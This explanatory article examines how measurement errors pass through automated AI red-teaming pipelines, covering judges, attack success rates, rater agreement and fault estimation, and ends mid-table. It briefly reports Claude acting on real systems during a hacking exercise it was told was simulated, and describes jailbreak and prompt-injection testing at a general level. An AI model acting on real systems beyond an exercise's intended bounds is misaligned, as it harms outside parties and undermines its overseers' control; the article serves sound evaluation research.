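# How errors pass through automated AI red-teaming and evaluation

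## The parts of an evaluation pipeline and how an error passes through them

An AI evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside body runs on an AI system to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Red-teaming is an adversarial evaluation in which testers try to make the system misbehave in order to find its faults. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games through cybersecurity to AI. The paper argues that the term should cover far more than attacks on a model, including scrutiny of how an organisation governs its systems. People have automated only the narrower activity of attacking a model, counting its failures and reporting the rate.

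CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compares red-teaming to a bank hiring a team to break into its own vault. A successful break-in reveals a weakness, while a failed one gives the bank some evidence of security, but only against the kind of attack the team was equipped for. A team with lockpicks and rope learns little about whether someone could persuade an employee to open the door. Anyone can see whether a vault is open, but deciding whether a chatbot's reply counts as a break-in takes judgement, and in a large test a person or a program has to make that judgement thousands of times.

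### From crowdworkers to agents

At first people did nearly all the work, writing test questions by hand and often reading the replies too. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to automate both tasks. One language model wrote the questions, the target model (the model under test) answered them, and a classifier marked the offensive answers. Later that year Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, partly so that others could use them to build automated attackers and classifiers. In October 2025 the AI developer Anthropic released Petri, a toolbox in which an "auditor" model plays out scenarios with the target and a "judge" model scores the transcripts. By May 2026 an agent could run a whole campaign. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic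 Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes one, built at the security firm Dreadnode, that takes a goal in plain language, picks and runs the attacks, grades the replies and writes up the findings. Anthropic followed in November with Anvil, a Claude-based system that searches for weaknesses in safeguards on its own. People still attack models too, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prize money for those who can break leading ones.

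Automating red-teaming makes sense because expert time is scarce and automated tools can work faster. Anthropic once estimated that probing a single field properly takes 100 hours or more of specialists' work. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release of Anthropic's Anvil, human testers in one bug bounty spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks on a biological-safety classifier. They found a high-severity jailbreak (an input that gets past the safeguards) for one of eight test questions, and weaker ones for three more. In a separate cybersecurity test, Anvil needed between half an hour and three and a half hours to break the safeguards in 24 combinations of task and model. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, so they deserve some caution. Dreadnode's claim to have compressed weeks into hours has less support.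 Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that nobody has formally compared Dreadnode's agent with expert human testers.

Automation also makes a test repeatable. Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, which would be hard to do with a fresh crowd of people each time. Automation also widens the search. The forum post *Petri* argues that a tester who can check only a handful of behaviours will miss much of what matters. Finally, automation spares people from reading vile material all day. Ganguli and colleagues worried enough about this to interview trust-and-safety professionals and let workers choose topics within their own tolerance. The worry is reasonable, but their surveys found that the workers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions.

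### The stages, and who does the work at each

A pipeline starts from a criterion, the rule that says what counts as a failure. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined when they asked workers to make the assistant behave badly, because they considered the concept complex and subjective. Each worker therefore applied a personal standard. A language-model judge needs a criterion to apply, and people now write it a rubric. The current version of Petri, which the nonprofit Meridian Labs maintains, scores transcripts with what Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* calls a consistent rubric. A trained classifier's criterion is implicit in its training examples, so nobody can simply read it. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) reviewed the red-teaming research of its day and found that it rarely addressed the problem of classifying harmful output.

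The next part is the test items, which are questions, goals or scenarios. Annotators used to write these one by one. Perez and colleagues generated half a million questions by prompting a language model to continue a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and they kept whatever contained a question mark. Petri comes with more than 170 scenario seeds, and Dreadnode's agent took its 68 goals from an existing dataset. AIMS's *Application*, a textbook chapter from a Stanford group that studies measurement in AI, warns that a set of items also needs harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything looks perfectly robust on a set made only of harmful ones.

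The attacker turns an item into an attempt. Ganguli's workers did this in conversations that mostly lasted one to four turns. An automated attacker drafts a message, receives the reply and tries again. Dreadnode's agent also chooses among more than 45 attack methods, and it ran 674 attacks and 7,727 trials in about three hours.

The target model receives these attempts inside a harness, which is the software and environment that runs the model and records what it does. Small choices in the harness change results. In the interface that Ganguli and colleagues built, each worker saw two replies at every turn and chose the more harmful one, so every attempt had two chances to succeed. A modern harness may include simulated tools, files and networks, so more can go wrong. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes three incidents in hacking exercises where the prompt stated that Claude was in a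 simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Claude did have internet access, and it treated real systems as part of the exercise. Careful grading could not have fixed this flaw in the test.

Then the judge decides whether a failure occurred. In the Ganguli study, the attackers graded themselves from 0 to 4. Perez and colleagues used a classifier. Most recent pipelines use a language model, and in Dreadnode's case study the same model served as both attacker and judge. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and resources and found AI scorers in over half of the tools that could run tests. None explicitly provided for human scoring, and their documentation didn't discuss how reliable the automated scores were.

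Aggregation turns the verdicts into a rate. A person used to tally the results and write a report. Software now does this instantly, and the rule it applies can affect the rate more than anything about the model. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals for which the judge reports a failure. If each try at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, and the tester counts a goal as met when any of *K* tries succeeds, the chance of meeting the goal is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. AIMS gives an example with *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, in which a 1 percent chance of success per try produces an ASR of about 98 percent.

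In Dreadnode's headline result, Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of 85 percent against Meta's Llama Scout, or 573 findings from 674 attacks. But the same table lists only 421 of the attacks (62.5 percent) as full or partial successes and the other 253 as refusals. The difference between 573 and 421 is 152, exactly the number of findings labeled "low", the lowest severity. That label covers scores from 0.3 up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 85 percent therefore seems to include 152 refusals counted as successful attacks, presumably because the judge gave them scores in that range.

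The last step is deciding whether to release the model, fix it or restrict it. Dheekonda and colleagues leave people to decide what risk is acceptable, but by then their platform has attached a severity label, a "critical" risk level and a set of compliance tags. Help Net Security warns that a dashboard with 232 critical findings is easy to mistake for security, even though someone still has to work out which findings are artefacts of the scorer.

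### What a judge's mistakes do to a rate

Suppose a pipeline collects 1,000 outputs, one per attack goal, and 40 of them are real failures. The judge misses some of these failures and wrongly flags some of the other outputs.

| | Judge reports a failure | Judge passes the output | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real failure | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Harmless output | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

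The base rate is the true share of failures, here 40 of 1,000 outputs, or 4 percent. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge reports, here 36 of 40, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes, here 912 of 960, or 95 percent, so the false positive rate is 5 percent. Even with sensitivity and specificity this high, the judge flags 84 outputs, of which 48 are harmless. The measured ASR is therefore 8.4 percent, more than double the true rate.

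The reason is that harmless outputs are so numerous that a small error rate among them outweighs everything the judge gets right. AIMS gives the general formula:

measured rate = sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

With the numbers above, that is 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.084. The same judge on a much weaker model, one that fails 60 percent of the time, would return 56 percent, slightly too low. At a base rate of one third its two kinds of mistake happen to cancel. So "how far off is this judge?" has no single answer; it depends on the model under test. (Formulas exist for working backwards to the true rate, given good estimates of the judge's errors.)

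Perez and colleagues' classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies to their half a million questions, or 3.7 percent. A false positive rate of 1 percent would by itself produce nearly 5,000 flags, more than a quarter of that total. The researchers advised testers with a flawed classifier to use it only to find candidates for people or other classifiers to confirm, and they considered missed failures worse than false positives.

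Computing sensitivity requires knowing which outputs were actual failures, and published figures often use a substitute for that knowledge. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that a system in which Claude assesses its own conversations catches 78 percent of harmful ones and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with 1 percent false positives. The 78 percent is measured against a more expensive classifier, so a harmful conversation that both systems miss does not lower it.

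### Random error and systematic error

Some of the error in a measured rate is random. Another 1,000 outputs from the same pipeline would probably not give exactly 84 flags, because a model's answers vary and the tester sees only a sample of them. The usual 95 percent interval here runs from about 6.7 to 10.1 percent. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of outputs, so a hundred times as many outputs would make the interval a tenth as wide, from about 8.2 to 8.6 percent.

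The true rate is still 4 percent, which is outside the interval at both 1,000 and 100,000 outputs, but the report looks far more precise at 100,000. The judge flags one harmless output in twenty. This is a systematic error that raises the measured rate on every run, so more runs don't reduce it. This matters a good deal for automated pipelines because they make it easy to add runs.

Repeated grading has the same limit. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) let a coding agent retrain a model to be safer, and had a second model grade each answer three times and take the average. Averaging reduces random variation in the grades, but if the grader misreads a certain kind of answer every time, the error remains in the average.

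### Inherited, hidden and amplified errors

An inherited error is one that the automated process copies from the manual process it replaces. Ganguli and colleagues used their crowdworkers' choices between pairs of replies to train a model that scores harmlessness, then used its scores as one measure of attack success. The scoring model therefore learned those workers' understanding of "harmful". About 50 of the roughly 300 workers also produced some 80 percent of the attacks. If the workers had tended to overlook subtly bad financial advice, for example, the scoring model would have had little chance to learn that it was harmful.

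An error can go unnoticed because automated results are so consistent. For example, a reply might open with a polite refusal and then supply the dangerous instructions anyway. Three human readers might split two to one over it, which would prompt someone to examine the reply and sharpen the criterion. An automated judge that relies mostly on the opening line passes the reply on every run. Its mistake may be no worse than the dissenting human's, but there is no disagreement to draw attention to it. Summary statistics make this worse because, as CSET notes, a single rate compresses the variation between individual replies and limits anyone's ability to check it.

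An amplified error grows through repetition, optimisation or reuse. Through repetition, a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces thousands of false findings in a run of half a million tests. Optimisation can amplify an error faster. Perez and colleagues also trained their attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the classifier labelled the target's reply offensive. In the most aggressive setting, it drew offensive replies over 40 percent of the time, and 78 percent of its questions contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Those replies may have been offensive, but if the classifier had been wrong about that kind of reply, training would have turned a rare error into one that affected most of the test.

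When the same attacks and grading rules are used to test many models, one error can affect every result. The security company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety results across models that uses attacks from its public competitions. Its benchmark for biological misuse covers 54 models. Reusing attacks makes efficient use of human ingenuity, but one bad item or faulty grading rule can distort all 54 published rates together, with no outlier to reveal the error.

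## Measuring the manual process before replacing it

A team has to measure its manual process before automating it to be able to tell later which errors are new and which the pipeline copied from the people it replaced. Suppose an automated judge agrees with a human reader on 80 percent of transcripts. That is poor if two human readers agree with each other on 95 percent, but if they also agree on only 80 percent, the judge matches a person about as well as another person would.

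Besides agreement, a team can also measure how much its human attackers differ in skill, how often they miss faults, how much they cost, and what small decisions they make without writing them down. Automation changes all of this at once, so a team that kept no record can't tell afterwards what improved.

### A manual campaign in detail

Ganguli and colleagues documented in unusual detail a manual red-teaming campaign they ran at Anthropic between November 2021 and June 2022. The models are long out of date, but the measurements are still useful. Crowdworkers, 307 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 from the freelancing site Upwork, attacked models of three sizes. Each size came in four versions, from a plain language model to one trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless. The researchers assigned versions at random and didn't tell workers which one they faced. By an automated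 harmlessness score, the version trained on human feedback became harder to attack as it grew, while the others showed no such trend. The version that was hardest to attack drafted 16 replies and kept the two least harmful, though it often stayed harmless by being evasive.

The workers rated their own attacks as successful about 35 percent of the time. Because "harmful" was undefined, that figure depends on the personal standards of several hundred workers as well as on the models. To see how much those standards differed, the researchers took 1,000 transcripts, 500 from each of two large models. Three new reviewers rated the attack's success in each transcript on the same scale from 0 to 4.

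### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of transcripts on which two readers give the same answer. It flatters readers who rarely flag anything, because two people who pass nearly every transcript will agree most of the time even if they never read one. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

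A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

| | Reader B: failure | Reader B: no failure | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reader A: failure | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Reader A: no failure | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The readers agree on 80 of the 100. Each reports a failure 30 percent of the time, so if they answered at random at those rates, they would both report one in 9 percent of cases (0.3 × 0.3) and both report none in 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7). Chance agreement is therefore 58 percent, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, which means the readers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

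Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Ganguli and colleagues compared four ratings of each transcript, one from the attacker and three from reviewers, and found a kappa of 0.32. Counting ratings of 3 and 4 as success and the rest as failure raised it to 0.49, because small differences no longer mattered. Leaving out the attackers' ratings raised it further, to 0.55 at most. Attackers apparently saw their own work somewhat differently from reviewers, so a team that switches from self-rated success to an outside judge should expect the success rate to change even if the model stays the same.

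Kappa can be low when failures are rare, even if readers agree on most transcripts. Suppose two readers agree on 90 transcripts out of 100, but only 2 of those are failures, and each reader flags 5 more that the other passes. Chance agreement is now 87 percent and kappa falls to 0.23, although raw agreement has gone up. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends reporting raw agreement next to kappa for this reason. But the low kappa also reflects a real problem, since the readers flagged 12 transcripts between them and agreed on only 2. That is worrying if the aim is to find out whether people can recognise a failure, and the four counts in the table show it better than either statistic.

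### How well experts agree

Replacing crowdworkers with experts does not guarantee that raters will agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health. They each rated every reply on eight factors with a shared rubric. The researchers measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from the replies and not from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. On one factor the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong judgement could do the most damage.

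Other clinicians were much more consistent on similar questions in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), with a reliability of about 0.77. They rated each dimension of a rubric by choosing among named categories, such as "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". Categories that state a consequence may be easier to apply than points on a scale, but the two studies also used different raters and material, so we can't tell how much the rubric contributed.

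Two recent studies of AI agents, systems that act through tools, also found fairly high agreement. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), a trained panel reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.82 on which steps in a workflow were harmful, after more than 200 hours of annotation. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) had two experts label the actions of phone-using agents. The 95 percent interval for kappa was 0.69 to 0.85 on 198 outputs and 0.57 to 0.91 on the 40 borderline cases alone. Borderline cases are usually the ones a team most wants to know about, but 40 are too few to distinguish middling agreement from nearly perfect agreement.

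The same raters can agree well on one question and badly on another. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports pairwise kappas of 0.74 to 0.82 on a yes-or-no field, 0.16 to 0.50 on a five-point scale, and 0.08 to 0.25 when raters scored intent. A team therefore needs to measure kappa separately for each question.

Rater agreement may also need to be measured separately for each target model. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) had 17 people rate how harmful replies were, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle ordered scales and missing ratings. Alpha was 0.80 overall, but 0.82 for replies from GPT-4o and only 0.53 for replies from Claude Sonnet 3.5. The most common disagreement was whether a reply was a refusal or a harmless answer. This lowers alpha without changing the number of harmful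 replies, so a low alpha can make a failure count seem less reliable than it is.

An agreement figure shows how reliable a single rater's verdict is only if the raters answered independently, so readers need to know whether it was computed before or after any discussion. In *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three experts first rated samples separately and then discussed the ambiguous ones until they reached consensus. The paper reports a kappa of 0.74 on samples that the experts had originally given three different labels. Those original labels show no agreement, so the 0.74 must describe the ratings after discussion. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, the experts worked without seeing each other's labels or the models' names, and the study computed kappa before a third expert settled their disputes.

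### When disagreement is information

Voting and averaging cancel most occasional slips, but the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues weren't slipping. Their average ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, always in the same direction, and in interviews each described a coherent way of practising. Their approaches centred on safety, on keeping the person engaged, and on cultural context. The average of such ratings may be a position that none of them holds. More raters would make that average steadier without making it any more correct. (With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common each approach is.)

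*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that preserves disagreement between annotators. In this Google DeepMind and Google study, 225 people attacked a model in 8,360 dialogues. Two annotators then used a four-point scale to rate whether the model had broken a particular rule, and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations, then added their own rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings.

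Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 after the researchers reduced it to two categories. Merging points had helped in the Anthropic study but didn't here, which suggests that many raters were on opposite sides of the cutoff, not just a point apart. The written reasons explain some of the disagreement. Raters differed on whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rule, and on whether to hold the model responsible when an attacker had tricked it. These disputes reveal gaps in the rule that better wording could close.

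A clearer rule won't remove every difference between raters. Weidinger and colleagues also compared raters who belonged to the demographic group under attack with raters who didn't. Members of the group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50 percent of cases, and outsiders in 41 percent. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a gap that chance could explain. (The paper gives the combined figure for outsiders as 30 percent in the text and 39 percent in the table, but neither is consistent with 41 percent on both rules.) Members more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. In a panel made up mostly of outsiders, a majority vote would override those objections, so they would be missing from the labels used to train a judge.

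An easy way to separate slips from real disagreements is to have raters judge some of the same transcripts again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier answers. Raters whose answers change are producing noise. If their answers stay the same but they still disagree with each other, the cause is probably an unclear rule or a difference in values, and their written reasons should show which.

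### More transcripts or more raters

With money for 1,000 ratings, a team can buy one rating each for 1,000 transcripts or ten ratings each for 100. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice by simulation. It fitted statistical distributions to five sets of real human ratings, including ratings of toxic comments and of chatbot safety, and used them to generate simulated human ratings and the outputs of two imaginary models. One model answered just as the human population would, and the other was slightly off. The study then varied the number of items and the number of raters per item to see which designs reliably identified the better model.

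Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the customary one to five raters per item are often too few. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for reliable results on at least one metric, and the reliable designs that used the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty add that the choice between more items and more raters depends on the metric. Extra items help more when a test scores models against the majority opinion, while extra raters are needed when it scores them against the full range of opinion.

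A red team usually wants something simpler than either, namely a failure rate. If raters' errors are independent, the variance of an estimated rate is

variance = B / N + W / (N × K)

where N is the number of transcripts, K is the number of raters for each, B is the variance between transcripts and W is the variance between raters reading the same transcript. With the total N × K fixed, the last term stays the same whatever the team does, so only a larger N helps. At the failure rate and level of agreement in the worked example above, 1,000 transcripts with one reading each give a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A hundred transcripts with ten readings each give about 3.5. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a related result by Dorner and Hardt, who found that large budgets can favour new items over repeat labels in certain comparisons between two models.

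The assumption of independence fails when one lenient person reads all 1,000 transcripts. Their leniency lowers the whole rate, and reading more transcripts won't correct it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tests a simulation that tracks the same raters across many items. For toxic comments, which people had originally rated in batches of 20, tracking raters increased the number of ratings needed for a reliable comparison of accuracy from 500 to 2,500. The paper recommends that datasets keep a lasting identifier for each rater, since nobody can check for this problem without one. It also shows that ten raters per item is not a general rule, because in the same toxicity data the design that needed the fewest ratings to compare accuracy used a single rater per comment.

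A sensible design for most red teams would be to divide a large set of transcripts among many raters, with one reading per transcript, and to have at least three people read a random subset of a few hundred to measure how well they agree. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more raters to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to clear ones. This is a good way to study hard cases, but the study's models often underestimated disagreement on the items that divided people most. Teams also have to exclude these extra ratings from the agreement figure, or it will describe only the hard cases.

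### Differences between attackers, and what they cost

The people who write attacks vary widely in how much they contribute and how effective they are. In the Anthropic campaign, about 50 workers did most of the attacking, and Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were much more effective than others. Their comparisons between models held up when they adjusted for these differences, but no adjustment can supply the attacks that the other 270 or so workers would have written if they had contributed more.

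Skill is just as uneven in competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants in one competition made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They warn that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes an event with 504 registrants, of whom 217 solved at least one challenge. Of those, 39 did so within an hour and 68 needed more than a day. A claim that an automated attacker "matches humans" is therefore hard to interpret without results for each participant, which are needed to tell whether it matched the typical participant or the best.

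How a team divides its time also matters. AIMS compares two 50-hour plans, one in which fifty testers spend an hour each on many kinds of attack and another in which five experts spend ten hours each on one kind. The broad plan covers more ground, while the deep one produces attacks hard enough to tell strong models apart. An automated system could do better than one plan but worse than the other.

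Ganguli and colleagues estimated that their crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, which is about $1.50 an attack. They thought that engineering and computing would raise the total at least tenfold. Cost per attack is a poor measure, though, because the researchers paid most workers for each set of five conversations, and some workers kept reusing one sentence with a few words changed. These repeated attacks lowered the cost per attack but taught the researchers very little.

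Hours per distinct fault would be more informative, but even hours per success would be an improvement, and they are easy to collect. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people worked in 45-minute sessions and made 82 attempts, 52 of them successful, so each success took about 17 minutes of participant time. On a workload questionnaire, participants rated effort higher than any other measure. Such strain limits how long a person can keep attacking well, so a comparison with a machine should include it.

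### Faults that nobody found

A list of faults doesn't show how many are missing from it. Two teams that work independently can make an estimate, using the method by which ecologists count fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 30 faults and another finds 24, with 12 faults on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 24, or half. If it also found half of all the faults that exist, its 30 imply a total of about 60. In general:

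estimated total = (faults found by team A × faults found by team B) / faults found by both

Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different faults, so about 18 remain unseen. This estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. A standard 95 percent interval for the total runs from about 42 to 75, so the teams could have missed almost no faults or more than 30.

The estimate is also biased, usually toward too few faults. The calculation assumes that a fault one team missed is no harder for the other team to find, but some faults are hard for everybody. Suppose there are 70 faults, 40 easy and 30 hard. The first team finds 60 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones, or 24 + 6 = 30. The second finds 45 percent of the easy ones and 20 percent of the hard ones, or 18 + 6 = 24. On average, 10.8 easy faults and 1.2 hard ones will be found by both teams, or 12 in all. These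 are the same three counts as before, so the calculation again gives 60 faults, 18 of them unseen, when 28 are actually unseen. The overlap consists mostly of easy faults, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are. If there were another 40 faults that neither team could find, the counts wouldn't change.

The Anthropic campaign shows how this can happen. The researchers attacked their own models informally and found a whole type of successful attack that was missing from the published data. Ganguli and colleagues also saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models had trained partly on Python. A second crowd with the same instructions and background would probably have missed the same things, and the overlap between the two crowds would have looked reassuring. The teams should therefore differ in skills and methods as much as possible. They shouldn't divide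 the territory between them, because that shrinks the overlap artificially and makes the estimate too high. (Planting known faults is another way to measure what a team misses, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.)

The method also needs a rule for deciding when two findings are the same fault. If one team files ten phrasings of a single weakness as ten faults, the estimate is meaningless.

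### Decisions that nobody wrote down

When the target model returns an empty reply or a tool crashes, a human tester will usually start again without recording the broken run. An automated pipeline needs an explicit rule for these cases, and without one it may well count an empty reply as safe. Suppose 40 of 200 runs break and 16 of the other 160 are failures. The failure rate is 10 percent of completed runs but 8 percent of all runs, so switching from manual to automated testing could lower the reported rate without any change in the model. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* had a written rule that gave incomplete and malformed actions their own label unless they did something unsafe.

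The success rate also depends on how ambiguous results are counted. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* reports 52 successful attempts, 16 unsuccessful ones and 14 ambiguous ones. The success rate is 63 percent if the ambiguous attempts count as unsuccessful, 76 percent if they are excluded, and 80 percent if they count as successes.

The choice of denominator can matter even more. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could see a model's reply before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of the 67,634 submissions. The paper gives both totals, explains how duplicates were removed, and says that nobody tuned the judge's pass mark on this data. The researchers also say they excluded a first wave of 4 scenarios, which would leave 37,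 but they report successes across 41, so it is unclear how they applied the exclusion.

Testers seldom mention that they restart, skip or merge runs when someone asks how they test, because they don't think of these as decisions. It works better to sit beside a few testers for a day and note each time they do it.

### The baseline record

Before it automates anything, a team should have the following on file:

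- every individual rating, with a lasting identifier for the rater and a note of whether it came before or after discussion
- the counts of agreement and disagreement for each question and each target model, with kappa calculated from them
- the raters' backgrounds and instructions, and the reasons they gave when they disagreed
- attempts, successes and hours for each attacker, along with how the team chose, instructed and paid them
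- a list of distinct faults showing who found each one, the rule for merging duplicates, and an estimate of the number missed
- the full cost, including engineering and review, per distinct fault
- every run that someone discarded or repeated, with the reason, and the denominator of every published rate
- the raw transcripts, with the exact versions of the target model and the harness

The ratings are the most urgent item because the team has to collect them before anyone sees an automated verdict on the same transcripts. A rater who knows the verdict can't give an independent rating.

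## Deciding and writing down what counts as a failure

An automated judge applies one criterion to everything it grades. A team that doesn't write its own criterion adopts the one built into whatever it borrows, such as another group's list of forbidden requests, a ready-made classifier or the judge prompt from an earlier paper.

### Inherited criteria

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers from major conferences to see where their definitions of harm came from. Only 5 papers wrote their own definition, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the question to the model that did the grading, and 23 gave no definition (a few papers combined approaches). For their list of harms, 53 papers reused an existing taxonomy and 4 proposed a new one. The review didn't cover preprints or company reports, so practice in industry may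 differ.

Borrowing a rule can be sensible, since a well-tested one may be better than one that a team writes in an afternoon, but the team also takes on the rule's details, which may be odd. A common word-matching judge counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase on a fixed list, and otherwise as a successful attack. The list that Wan and colleagues tested has 37 phrases, including "never", "is not" and "Hello!". A reply that gave full instructions for a crime would count as a refusal if it remarked that the work "is not" difficult.

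Gaps in a classifier are harder to spot. OpenAI's Moderation tool, a general filter for harmful text, has no category for misinformation, so a team that grades attacks with it has in effect decided that writing fake news is not a failure. Anyone can read a judge prompt, but it may give little detail. One that Wan and colleagues took from the literature only has the judge rate harmfulness from 1 to 5, and it doesn't include the user's request.

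### From a concept to a judge

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn a vague concern into a number. Its framework comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure disputed concepts such as democracy. A test starts from a concept, such as "safety", that people understand in different ways. The testing team picks one meaning and writes a precise definition of which replies to which requests are undesirable.

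The definition implies an ideal criterion, which the paper calls an oracle and writes as *s*. It returns 1 for an undesirable reply and 0 for any other, without error. If the definition comes from a company's usage policy, *s* is an expert's ruling on whether the reply breaks the policy. Nobody can get such a ruling on thousands of replies, so the pipeline uses a judge, *J*, instead. The ASR the team reports is therefore how often *J* returns 1, though the team wants to know how often *s* would.

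The judge *J* can differ from the definition *s*, and a team can measure this by having people label a sample of replies. The definition can also miss the concept, and labels don't help with that. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of defining an undesirable reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A word search would apply that definition perfectly, so the resulting ASR would be exactly right, but it would have nothing to do with safety. A claim that a judge is "90 percent accurate" has a similar weakness if the study never defined a failure, because the judge then has no *s* to match.

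The requests have to fit the definition too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts that Chu and colleagues had published for comparing attacks, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies. When Chu and colleagues sent each prompt once with no attack, the models' replies counted as failures 31 to 52 percent of the time, and 80 to 94 percent of the time in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were harmless. For example, no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid answering two of the "adult content" prompts, a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

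Chouldechova and colleagues compared each of the ten prompts about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. The policy prohibited political campaigning, including campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. Complying would clearly have violated the policy for one prompt and clearly not for two; the other seven were borderline. Most of the prompts began with "can you" or something similar, so a model could reasonably take them as questions about its abilities. One asked whether the model could write policy proposals for a candidate, and Meta's Llama 3 asked for more details. The prompt whose answer would clearly have violated the policy asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused.

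Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR of over 80 percent for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took it as a sign that the models were failing to enforce an explicit ban. With one clear violation among ten prompts, most of that figure must come from prompts where it is debatable whether an answer breaks the policy at all. Several of the borderline cases turn on the policy's ban on "facilitating" campaigning. Does general advice facilitate a campaign if only someone with technical skills could follow it? A written criterion could settle that before anyone grades a reply. (Chouldechova and colleagues give counts only for the political prompts, so the share of bad prompts among all 160 is unknown.)

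### Eight judges on the same replies

Wan and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by grading the same replies with eight judges: word matching, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with four prompts from the literature. The 2,080 replies came from running two attacks on two of Meta's open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, the dataset that the papers in their review reused most. The first author also labelled the 1,040 replies from the weaker attack by hand, following a written rule and without seeing the judges' verdicts, and found 48 failures.

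| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Kappa with human labels | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Word matching | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
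| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no stated criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
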